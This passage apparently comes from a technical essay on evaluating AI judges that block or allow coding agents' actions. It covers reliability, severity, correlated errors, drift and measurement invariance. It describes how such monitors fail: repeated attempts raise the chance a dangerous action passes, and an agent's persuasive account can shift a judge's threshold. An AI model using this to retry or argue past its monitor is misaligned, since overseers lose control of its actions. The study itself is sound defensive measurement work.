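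KR-20 has no term for the judge, and a single judge under a single prompt provides no second set of verdicts for comparison. Suppose a judge always treats "clean up" as permission to delete. Its verdicts could be identical to those of an accurate judge on a different test, where users had given permission. Consistent mistakes can even raise KR-20. If the errors in Zhu's study had been scattered at random, it would have averaged 0.47, but they clustered in particular answers and questions, which brought it back up to 0.52.

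Zhu recommends calculating every such coefficient on the reference labels as well. If the two values are close, the coefficient reveals little about the judge, and the evaluator should rely on error rates, which show how often the judge erred and in which direction. In this study the judge accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected 0.1% of present ones. Zhu also tested a coefficient designed for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of five claims, the coefficient was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the error-free labels, although 92.8% of the judge's decisions were correct.

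An evaluator without labels can vary the wording. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that always gave the same verdicts under a fixed wording, and so would score perfectly on reruns, had an average Φ of 0.865 across three wordings. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, since 90% of the simulated studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99. Zhu has not yet run this design on a real judge.

### Seven judges and a cut-off of 0.7

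Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, varied the wording of prompts for seven real judges, which rated summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and generated images. Each prompt had three variants, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms.

Item response theory comes from the analysis of exams. It treats each score as the product of a hidden quality in the thing scored and of the properties of the question. For a yes-or-no rating, the model is

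P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_w(θ_c − β_w)))

where θ_c is the quality of case *c*, β_w is the quality at which wording *w* makes yes and no equally likely, and α_w is how sharply the probability rises around that point. Longer rating scales have several thresholds.

Choi and colleagues derived two measures from the model. For prompt consistency, they calculated how much θ varied among cases with the same rating, and then how much that figure changed from one wording to another. They accepted a variation of up to 10% of its mean. The other measure, marginal reliability, is

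ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + E[σ²])

where θ̂ is the estimated quality of a case and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. They accepted values of at least 0.7.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o's ratings of the fluency of summaries had a variation of only 6%, compared with 60% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All seven judges had high marginal reliability on images, between 0.80 and 0.96, but none met the consistency standard there. More detailed instructions generally made ratings of dialogue less sensitive to wording but did little to improve marginal reliability.

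According to Choi and colleagues, a low ρ suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the cases differ. If the cases are all about equally good, Var(θ̂) is small and even an excellent judge's ρ may fall below 0.7.

Choi and colleagues' results fit this objection. When the judges rated whether dialogue was understandable, all seven had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53, although most of them scored above 0.7 on the other dialogue criteria. That all seven scored low on the same criterion suggests a problem with the cases or the rating scale more than with the judges' ability. Almost any judge could fail the cut-off on a gate's ordinary traffic, where nearly every action is acceptable.

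### What happens when errors repeat

Repeatability matters in practice because agents try again, and auto mode pauses only after three blocks in a row. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the agent can make at most three proposals at each step. Suppose a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions, and an agent makes three equivalent attempts at one. If the judge's errors are independent each time, the chance that at least one attempt passes is

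1 − (1 − 0.17)³ = 43%.

If a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions and repeats its errors exactly, the chance that at least one of three attempts at the same action passes is also 17%. Most judges probably fall between repeating their errors exactly and making them at random. If a judge always misses 10% of dangerous actions and misses the rest at random often enough to average 17%, at least one of three attempts passes 29% of the time. A single miss rate can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator should submit each dangerous action several times.

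Random errors are easier to fix than errors the judge repeats. Suppose a gate runs the judge three times and blocks whenever any run returns a block verdict. If errors are independent, the miss rate would fall from 17% to 0.5%, while the false-block rate would rise from 0.4% to about 1.2%. If the errors repeat exactly, the extra runs change nothing. Majority voting can't correct repeated errors either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that text judges needed 11 runs on average for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching their 50-run verdict, but a judge's usual verdict may still be wrong.

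A different model might catch the errors that one judge repeats. If two judges must both allow an action, each has miss rate *m*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of dangerous actions that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* at 17%, this is 2.9% if the errors are independent but about 10% if *r* is 0.5.

Studies of text judges suggest that it is unrealistic to assume different judges make independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. By the usual formula, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* judges with average error correlation *r*, they provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence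 as 3.51 independent ones, and that choosing different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Using more accurate models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated. It also found higher correlations among models from the same developer.

Judges of actions can also err together because they often lack the same evidence. If neither judge can see what a Makefile does, a second opinion adds little.

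Jing and colleagues measured the downside of adding a second reviewer on 1,215 requests to formal permission systems. They combined the saved verdicts of three models and approved a request only if every model in the combination allowed it.

| Models that must allow | Wrong approvals (of 448 forbidden) | Lawful approvals (of 767 permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
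| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Safeguard | 11 | 503 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and lost only eight lawful ones. Replacing Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-27B was better still, because Qwen3.5-27B alone made the same single mistake as the pair and approved 109 more lawful requests.

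The table also shows that Qwen3.5-9B and Safeguard made many of the same errors. Qwen3.5-9B approved 11 of the 12 forbidden requests that Safeguard wrongly approved. If its errors had been independent of Safeguard's, it would have approved about 7 of them, because it wrongly approved 58% of the forbidden requests overall.

More than a third of these test requests were forbidden, which makes a second reviewer look more useful than it would if forbidden requests were rare. If only one request in a thousand were forbidden and the same rates held, Safeguard would veto about 100,000 lawful requests for each wrong approval by Qwen3.5-27B that it prevented. That estimate is very rough because it depends on a single error, but the 171 vetoes are enough to show that the second reviewer would be a serious nuisance.

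## Strict and lenient judges

A judge that blocks many permitted requests may be bad at telling them from forbidden ones, or it may block on slight suspicion. The first problem calls for a better model or better evidence, while the second may need only a change of instructions. Making a judge stricter lowers its miss rate and raises its false-block rate even if it recognizes danger no better than before, so neither rate alone can show which problem a judge has.

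Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in 1966, separates them by using both rates. It assumes that each action gives the judge some amount of evidence of danger, and that the judge blocks when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence varies among safe actions and among dangerous ones, forming two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the curves is the judge's discrimination, and the position of the threshold is its severity. Let *H* be the share of dangerous actions that the judge blocks, *F* its false-block rate, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

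*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

A judge that blocks safe and dangerous actions equally often has a *d*′ of 0. The threshold *c* is 0 when it lies midway between the curves, negative for a stricter judge and positive for a more lenient one.

Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same permission contexts in three runs, and the number of operations it allowed varied widely. Most of the change between runs was in severity, with *c* going from −0.6 to −1.2 and then to 0.1, while *d*′ was 2.3, 2.5 and 2.1 (with a small correction, because *z* is infinite at 100%).

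### Auto mode's two stages

The same formulas apply to the rates that Anthropic, OpenAI and the AmPermBench researchers published.

| Judge and dangerous cases | Dangerous actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage, overeager actions | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Auto mode, both stages, overeager actions | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Auto mode, both stages, generated data leaks | 94.3% | 0.4% | 4.2 | 0.54 |
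| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 0.9% | 3.7 | 0.53 |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench actions the judge reviewed | 29.7% | 31.9% | −0.1 | 0.50 |

The first stage has a nearly neutral threshold, and adding the second makes the gate much more lenient. The second stage also seems to improve discrimination. The two stages together caught 83% of the overeager actions. If Anthropic had instead made the first stage more lenient until it blocked 0.4% of safe actions, with *d*′ still at 2.9, that stage alone would have caught only 59%.

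This argument assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which the evidence varies more among dangerous cases than among safe ones. That is plausible at a gate, where dangerous actions range from uploading passwords to deleting a branch the user might have wanted gone. If the curve for dangerous actions were about 2.3 times as wide as the curve for safe ones, a judge could produce both of auto mode's pairs of rates just by moving its threshold. Two pairs of rates can't show which explanation is right, but graded scores from the judge could, because each score can serve as a threshold with its own pair of rates. Together the pairs trace a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination without assuming that the evidence follows bell curves.

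The rates also come from separate samples of dangerous and safe actions, and with 52 overeager cases, the second *d*′ could be anywhere between about 3.2 and 4.0. Changing the dangerous cases changes both *d*′ and *c*. Auto mode's *c* is lower on data leaks than on overeager actions, even though its false-block rate is the same, because leaks are easier to recognize, which moves the midpoint between the curves. Evaluators comparing how strict two judges are should therefore test them on the same cases. Auto-review's *d*′ is close to auto mode's, but the two companies used such different cases that this is weak evidence about which judge discriminates better.

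The last row is the most worrying because the judge blocked a slightly higher share of the safe AmPermBench actions it reviewed than of the dangerous ones. Its discrimination was therefore about zero, and stricter instructions alone would not have helped.

### How an agent's account can change severity

A judge's threshold can also depend on how the agent presents its work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one of the user's requirements, and the models were always shown a review that revealed any fault. The researchers varied whether each review named its restaurant and how fully the assistant explained its choice. The explanations ranged from none to a detailed account that, for faulty recommendations, claimed the assistant had verified the broken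 requirement.

A confident account made the judges stricter. When the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the judges rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the fullest one. The effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next's rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each rose by about ten points. Labelling each review with its restaurant removed much of the problem, though three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew longer.

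Chen and colleagues conclude that the threshold moved while discrimination stayed about the same, since *d*′ was 2.4 with no account and 2.7 with the fullest one. Their evidence is stronger for the change in threshold than for stable discrimination. The judges missed about four of 285 faulty recommendations without an account and none with the fullest one. If they had missed four in both conditions, *d*′ would have fallen to about 1.9. When a judge catches nearly everything, a few verdicts determine its *d*′, so a test of discrimination needs harder cases.

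Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its judge because it worries that the agent could persuade the judge to allow too much. In this experiment, the agent's messages caused false blocks instead, but the text the judge read contained proof of each error. A judge deciding whether a request to "clean up" covers a deletion has no such proof, so it may be easier to persuade.

### Several judges on one scale

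Signal detection needs reference labels. The Rasch model, a kind of item response theory, can compare judges' severity without them. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, give its basic form, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds a term for the rater. For a judge that blocks or allows, it becomes

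log(P(block) / P(allow)) = θₙ + *s*ⱼ − δₖ

where θₙ is the danger of action *n*, *s*ⱼ is the severity of judge *j*, and δₖ is the difficulty of criterion *k*. A criterion such as "this could lose data" is easy to meet, and "this will certainly destroy the only copy" is harder. If a gate asks only for a single verdict, there is one criterion and δ drops out. Studies of marking usually subtract severity instead of adding it, because a strict marker gives lower scores.

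Severity on this scale matters most for borderline actions. If one judge blocks an action half the time, a judge one unit stricter blocks it 73% of the time. If the more lenient judge blocks an action 5% of the time, the stricter one blocks it about 13% of the time.

Judges must have cases in common before their strictness can be compared. Suppose one judge has screened only a bank's agents and another only a game studio's, and the first blocks more. The bank's actions may be more dangerous or its judge may be stricter, and the model fits both explanations equally well. Having both judges rule on some of the same actions links them. Two judges can also be linked through a third that shares cases with each of them. Developers can do better by replaying every saved case through every judge, which would be impractical with human raters.

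With two judges and one criterion, the calculation is simple. For any action, the model gives

P(only A blocks) / P(only B blocks) = exp(*s*_A − *s*_B),

provided the judges' errors are otherwise independent. The danger of the action cancels out. If A alone blocks 60 actions and B alone blocks 15, A is stricter by log(60/15), or about 1.4 units. Actions that both judges block or both allow don't affect the estimate, so thousands of harmless commands add nothing.

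The cancellation depends on the standard model's assumption that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains that this assumption may be unrealistic. A judge that blocked half of all actions at random would look strict on mostly safe actions and lenient on mostly dangerous ones. More general models let judges differ in consistency as well as severity, but they need more data.

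The model also can't correct for a mistake that every judge makes. If all of them treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, its estimate of the force-push's danger will be too low. To avoid this, an evaluator can use reference labels to fix the danger values of some actions.

### Twelve models marking essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, applied a many-facet Rasch model to scores given by 12 LLMs from four providers. It fixed its main hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. The LLMs scored 2,377 student essays, of which 977 were practice answers for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were in English. Each LLM scored every essay three times, except for one LLM that its provider withdrew before it had marked the English essays.

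On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. This range of 219 points is more than an essay would lose by dropping a full step on all five of the exam's criteria. Yet every model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because taking 200 points off every essay leaves it unchanged.

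Two trained people had marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range across 11 models will usually exceed the gap between two people, but after allowing for this, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models. When the researcher reworded the marking instructions, the models kept nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese but not in English. Severity therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, so a developer can't rely on a single severity figure for each model.

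The audit's test with a pass mark of 600 is the closest parallel to a gate. Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the stricter models, failed 56% of all essays when the human scores would have passed them. Correcting its severity by adjusting its average to match 100 human-scored essays reduced that share to 10%, but it then passed another 16% that should have failed. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

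Cong and colleagues found a similar limit with 17 small open models and 1,600 news summaries. They measured how far ratings still strayed from a statistical model's predictions after allowing for severity. People and the language models mostly had trouble with different summaries, with a correlation of only 0.15 across individual criteria. The language models had particular difficulty with factual consistency. At a gate, an evaluator could use large departures from the predicted ratings to help choose which verdicts a person should check.

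### Nine models rating hate speech

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine models with people on a scale already set from human ratings. In an earlier project, 11,143 people answered ten questions about online comments, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the human estimates of each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty, then estimated how readily the models flagged 70 reference comments.

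All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. The paper calls this low severity because it uses "severity" to mean flagging less. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52.

However, a single severity figure leaves out a good deal of variation. The nine models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech overall, but generally less ready than expected to say it dehumanized people or called for violence. Reversing the order of the questions made four models flag significantly less. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by nearly half. Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

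In both studies the models mostly found more fault than people did, but the same may not be true of a gate. Auto mode wrongly blocks very few safe actions, and its designers added a second stage to achieve this. A gate's strictness also depends on how it uses its model. The five gates that Sharma and colleagues tested all used the same judge model, but some refused far more necessary calls than others. The method of the two studies should carry over to gates, because it is easy to replay the same actions through several judges. But neither study shows how widely judges of shell commands differ in severity, or whether a gap measured on destructive commands would hold for misread consent.

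### Detecting a change in the judge

The essay audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. Severity shifted in all five.

| Change of model | Shift in average score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The shifts went in different directions, even within one model family. In four of the five cases, agreement with people changed as well as severity, though the researcher had predicted that only severity would change. All the models ran on one cloud platform, so its software may have caused part of the shifts. Someone tracking a school's results would have seen the move from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 as a 133-point decline in the students' writing. Similarly, a stricter judge could raise a gate's block rate and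 make an unchanged agent look more dangerous.

The remedy is to have both versions judge the same fixed set of anchor cases. In simulations added after the original plan, *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 20 anchor essays could detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100. Monitoring agreement with human scores was less efficient and did not show whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

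Twenty anchors would be too few for most gates, because a block-or-allow verdict contains much less information than a score out of 1,000. Only anchors whose verdict changes count as evidence of a shift. An ordinary sign test at the 5% level can detect a shift only if at least six verdicts change in the same direction, which is 30% of a set of 20. If a new judge changed 10% of the verdicts from block to allow and 2% from allow to block, the test would detect the shift only about half the time, even with 100 anchors.

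Borderline actions make the best anchors, because no plausible update will change the verdict on a clear-cut action such as listing a folder. But borderline verdicts also change on identical reruns, so the evaluator should judge each anchor several times with both versions. She should save the old version's verdicts in advance, because the provider may withdraw that version, as happened during the audit. She should also exclude cases where the policy has changed on purpose. Anthropic's judge now allows pushes to the main branch that it used to block, and counting those changes as drift would make the new judge look more lenient than it is.

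### Choosing the threshold

How strict a judge should be depends on what its errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that an action should not run, *C*_M the cost of a miss and *C*_F the cost of a false block. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pC*_M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_F. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > *C*_F / (*C*_F + *C*_M).

If missing a dangerous action is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the gate should block any action with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%.

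A false block wastes half a minute, and users may turn off a gate that keeps interrupting them. OpenAI gave a similar reason for making its code-reviewing agent raise fewer false alarms about bugs, even though it then missed somewhat more real ones.

If a false block counts as 1 and a miss as 100, and 10 in 10,000 actions are again dangerous, the weighted total of errors at auto mode's March rates is about 210 with both stages and about 915 with the first stage alone. With no gate, it would be 1,000.

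Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold for a judge with a given *d*′. If the curves are equally wide and π is prevalence, it is

*c* = (1/*d*′) × log((1 − π)*C*_F / (π*C*_M)).

For a *d*′ of 3.6 and the costs above, the best *c* is 0.64, slightly stricter than auto mode's 0.85. The gate would then miss about 12% of dangerous actions and wrongly block 0.7% of safe ones, for a total cost of about 195. The saving over auto mode's threshold is too small to justify much effort. Auto mode's threshold would be best if a miss cost about 47 times as much as a false block, or about 470 times as much if dangerous actions were ten times rarer. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how common dangerous actions are, so outsiders can't infer from the published rates how the company values the two errors.

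Telling a judge how bad each kind of mistake is can change its probability estimates as well as its decisions. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 720 code patches, half of which had failed their tests. Each model gave the probability that a patch would fail and then accepted or rejected it. How bad a mistake would be has no bearing on whether a patch works, so this information should change only the decision. But when the models were told that accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and were given the matching decision threshold, their probabilities changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. For three of the models, this was clearly more than the variation between identical reruns. In one group of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave the stated threshold as its probability 37 times.

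The resulting decisions were worse than rejecting every patch. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities that the models had given under equal costs and applied the 10-to-1 threshold in ordinary code. This reduced all four models' losses, but they then accepted almost nothing. A design that combined a probability given without reference to costs with a second model's score accepted 58% to 68% of patches at equal costs and none at 10 to 1. Half the patches were faulty, and the models were so poor at telling them from sound ones that no patch looked safe enough to accept.

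Dangerous actions are much rarer at a gate, so a strict threshold need not block everything. But if a developer calibrates a judge's probabilities on a test set in which half the actions are dangerous, those probabilities will be far too high for ordinary use. When only one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reported 50% corresponds to an actual chance of about 0.1%. To apply the 1% threshold, the gate should block only when the judge reports at least 91%.

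## Whether the same standard applies to every agent and setting

A judge's severity is an average over everything it screens, and an average can hide unequal treatment. A judge might be lenient towards one agent and strict towards another, or recognize a destructive command on Linux but not its Windows equivalent. Psychometricians say that a test has measurement invariance if it has no such differences. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, takes the formal definition from Mellenbergh (1989): among people with the same ability, the distribution of scores must not depend on group membership. For a judge that blocks or allows, this becomes

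P(block | θ, *g*) = P(block | θ)

where θ is the action's true danger, taking account of both the possible harm and what the user has permitted, and *g* is the group the action comes from. Groups could be defined by the agent's model, the user's language, the operating system, the tool or the type of harm.

*Position* (2025) argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people. It explains that comparisons between populations are valid only if the measurement is invariant across them. A company that ranks its agents by how often a judge blocks them makes such a comparison. If the judge is stricter with one agent, the ranking partly reflects that difference in strictness.

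A judge can pass a check for equal standards across one grouping and still apply different standards within those groups. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not between age groups within each sex. Similarly, a judge could treat two agents alike overall while being stricter with the first on Windows and with the second on Linux.

### Levels of invariance

Suppose a judge scores each action on several criteria, such as how hard it is to reverse and how many people it affects. A standard model of the score on criterion *i* is

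*x*ᵢ = τᵢg + λᵢgθ + ε

where τ is the score at zero danger, λ is how steeply the score rises with danger, and ε is random error. Researchers usually test three levels of invariance in order.

| Level | What must be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect danger |
| Metric | Also the slopes, λ |
| Scalar | Also the starting points, τ |

Metric invariance allows researchers to compare how scores change with danger, but comparing average scores also requires scalar invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, an analysis of European survey data, cites Horn and McArdle, Meredith, and Vandenberg and Lance for configural invariance. For metric and scalar invariance, it draws mainly on Vandenberg and Lance and on Steenkamp and Baumgartner.

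Meredith argued that fairness also requires equal random error. This matters at a gate because its verdict depends on a threshold. If a judge's scores for one agent are noisier, more of that agent's mildly dangerous actions will cross the threshold by chance, even if the average scores are equal.

Differential item functioning is a failure of invariance on a particular item. In an exam, it means that equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. When a judge screens agents' actions, the item could be a kind of action, such as a force-push. The judge might treat two agents alike on most commands but block one agent's force-pushes more often than equally dangerous ones from the other. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* relates differential item functioning to the levels of invariance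 above. Unequal starting points produce the uniform kind, in which one group scores higher at every level of the trait. Unequal slopes produce the non-uniform kind, in which the gap changes with the level of the trait and may reverse.

### When a stricter verdict is justified

A judge can block more actions on a production server than on a test server without violating invariance. A miss does more harm in production, so the best threshold for blocking is lower there. When it is unclear whether the user authorized a restart, the judge should be more willing to block it in production. But if the user has clearly authorized that exact restart, possible harm is no longer a good reason to block it, unless a hard-deny rule applies.

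*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. It recommends deliberately applying different standards by tuning the classifiers to deny high-risk permissions and grant low-risk ones. It also found that one classifier's unnecessary grants were unevenly spread across types of permission. This could be a fault, or some permissions may be harder to classify.

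The agent's identity is a harder case. If one model often makes up job names, a judge that cannot see tool output might make fewer errors overall by trusting that model less. It would then block some sound actions because that model proposed them, which violates invariance. A developer could reasonably accept this, but it is better to give the judge evidence of where the job name came from.

### A Mantel-Haenszel test for two agents

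If agent Y proposes more dangerous actions than agent X, a fair judge will block Y more often. A test of invariance must therefore compare actions of similar danger. The Mantel-Haenszel method, published in 1959 for studies of disease, compares the agents within each level of danger and then combines the results. In this invented example, each agent has 100 actions at each level.

| Danger label | X's actions blocked | Y's actions blocked | Odds ratio, Y to X |
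|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 10 | 2.11 |
| High | 70 | 80 | 1.71 |

At each level, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of Y's actions that the judge blocks and allows, *c* and *d* the same numbers for X, and *n* the total. The common odds ratio is

Σ(*ad*/*n*) / Σ(*bc*/*n*) = (4.75 + 12) / (2.25 + 7) = 1.81.

Among actions with the same danger label, the odds of a block are about 1.8 times as high for Y as for X. This odds ratio differs from the ratio of block counts, which is only 1.14 among high-danger actions, where the judge blocks 80 of Y's and 70 of X's. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.03 to 3.2, so even with 400 actions, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

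The common odds ratio can also miss differences that vary with the level of danger. If the judge had blocked 80 of X's high-danger actions and 70 of Y's, it would be stricter with Y on low-danger actions and with X on high-danger ones. These differences would mostly cancel, giving a common odds ratio of 0.82, which is not significantly different from 1. An evaluator should therefore check the results at each danger level as well as the combined figure.

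### How danger labels can create a false difference

An odds ratio of 1.81 does not prove that the judge treats the agents differently, because actions with the same label may not be equally dangerous. For example, danger might really have four levels, with the judge's chance of blocking an action depending only on its level.

| True danger | Label | Chance of a block | X's actions | Y's actions |
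|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Low | 1% | 80 | 55 |
| Doubtful | Low | 21% | 20 | 45 |
| Serious | High | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Grave | High | 90% | 50 | 75 |

This judge is perfectly invariant. On average, it blocks 5 of X's low-danger actions and 10 of Y's, and 70 of X's high-danger actions and 80 of Y's, as in the example. The apparent bias comes from combining four danger levels into two.

Wrong labels can have the same effect. Suppose the judge blocks 5% of low-danger actions and 80% of high-danger ones, whichever agent proposes them. If only 20 of the 400 labels (5%) are wrong, with 7 of Y's "low" actions really high-danger and 13 of X's "high" actions really low-danger, the expected counts are again almost exactly those in the example. Even random labelling errors can create a difference if one agent proposes dangerous actions more often, because a larger share of its actions labelled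 "low" will really be dangerous.

Errors on this scale are realistic. Ji and colleagues report that a person who rechecked 50 of the model-assigned labels in AmPermBench, the test of auto mode on ambiguous requests, disagreed with six. Some of the disagreements were about whether editing a file instead of using the command-line tool made an authorized change unsafe. Disagreements like these could create a false difference between tools.

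For the same reason, unequal miss rates or false-block rates do not prove that a judge is biased. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, showed that an invariant test will generally have different error rates in groups that differ on the trait it measures. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected part of that result and extended it, for a broad family of distributions, to any accept-or-reject decision whose chance of acceptance rises with the trait. For a gate, this means that if agent Y's actions are more dangerous on average than another agent's but equally spread out in danger, an invariant judge will generally miss a smaller share of Y's dangerous actions and wrongly block a larger share of its safe ones.

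Equalizing the error rates would require a different threshold for each agent, so equally dangerous actions would have different chances of being blocked. Borsboom and colleagues consider invariance the better definition of an unbiased test, but doubt that any single definition captures fairness. At a gate, the case for invariance seems stronger, because agents have no claim to equal error rates. But users may reasonably object if requests in their language lead to more wrongly blocked actions.

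### Changing one irrelevant feature

Although θ is never observed directly, evaluators can use matched pairs to test invariance with much less reliance on trustworthy danger labels. An evaluator takes a saved action, changes one feature that should not matter, and submits both versions to the judge. Both versions are equally dangerous, so the verdicts should match even if nobody knows which verdict is correct.

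Suppose an evaluator submits each of 200 actions twice, once with the user's request in English and once with it in Hindi. The judge blocks 12 actions only in Hindi and 3 only in English, and gives the other 185 the same verdict in both languages. If language made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the judge is stricter in Hindi. Random variation between runs would also change some verdicts, but it should do so about equally in both directions.

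The pairs don't show whether the 12 extra blocks are mistakes. The judge is too lenient in English if those actions were dangerous, and too strict in Hindi if they were safe. To find out which, the evaluator needs safety labels for only the 15 actions whose verdicts differed.

The method works best for features she can change without altering anything else, such as the name of the agent's model in the transcript. Translating a transcript can make consent in it sound firmer or more tentative. A Windows command may not do exactly what its Linux counterpart does, so she should run both and compare their effects. Swapping the agent's name does not test how the judge treats that agent's habits, such as long chained commands, and those habits might lead to unequal treatment in practice.

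A judge that ignores the evidence and blocks everything could pass all these tests, because its verdict never changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured this risk in seven judges of text, using small edits that changed either what a text claimed or only its style. At settings chosen to keep the judges steady under style edits, they scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responsiveness to changed claims. They often noticed when a claim became broader but mostly missed when it became more certain. A judge with a similar weakness that screens actions could treat "maybe delete the branch" as "delete the branch".

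Evaluators therefore also need pairs in which the correct verdict changes, like the permission contexts that Jing and colleagues built. A judge should get credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. In their test of formal permission rules, Qwen3.5-9B was right on 69% of single requests but got both verdicts right in only 4 of 24 linked pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B got both right in 23.

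### Risk levels and tasks in AmPermBench

No published study appears to have formally tested a judge of agents' actions for measurement invariance. The closest evidence is the breakdown of AmPermBench by risk level and task. Half of the benchmark's prompts concern a low-impact setting, such as a development queue, and half a high-impact one, such as a production queue.

| | Low-risk setting | High-risk setting |
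|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 8 of 67 (11.9%) | 19 of 75 (25.3%) |
| Safe actions blocked | 6 of 65 (9.2%) | 16 of 46 (34.8%) |

The Mantel-Haenszel formula gives a common odds ratio of 3.4 for these counts. If the actions were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1.7 to 6.8, but several actions often came from the same prompt, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gate was clearly stricter in high-risk settings, and the extra strictness affected safe actions at least as much as dangerous ones.

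Some of those blocks may have been justified. Ji and colleagues counted an action as safe if its target matched the ticket, owner and setting in the request. In their vaguest prompts, the request was only that a stale job "could use attention", which does not clearly mean the agent should cancel it. Under Anthropic's standard of consent, a judge could reasonably block that cancellation, especially in production.

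The gate wrongly blocked 11% of safe actions in job cancellation and 33% in service restarts. These rates don't show that the judge is three times as strict about restarts, because 40 of the 57 safe actions in job cancellation were file edits that the judge never saw. The next table uses Ji and colleagues' counts for file edits to separate the judge's results from the gate's.

| Task | Missed by the gate | Missed by the judge | Wrongly blocked by the gate | Wrongly blocked by the judge |
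|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cancellation | 17 of 32 (53%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 6 of 57 (11%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Artifact cleanup | 78 of 84 (93%) | 29 of 35 (83%) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 to 4 |
| Branch cleanup | 17 of 22 (77%) | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Service restart | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 13 of 38 to 40 (about 33%) |

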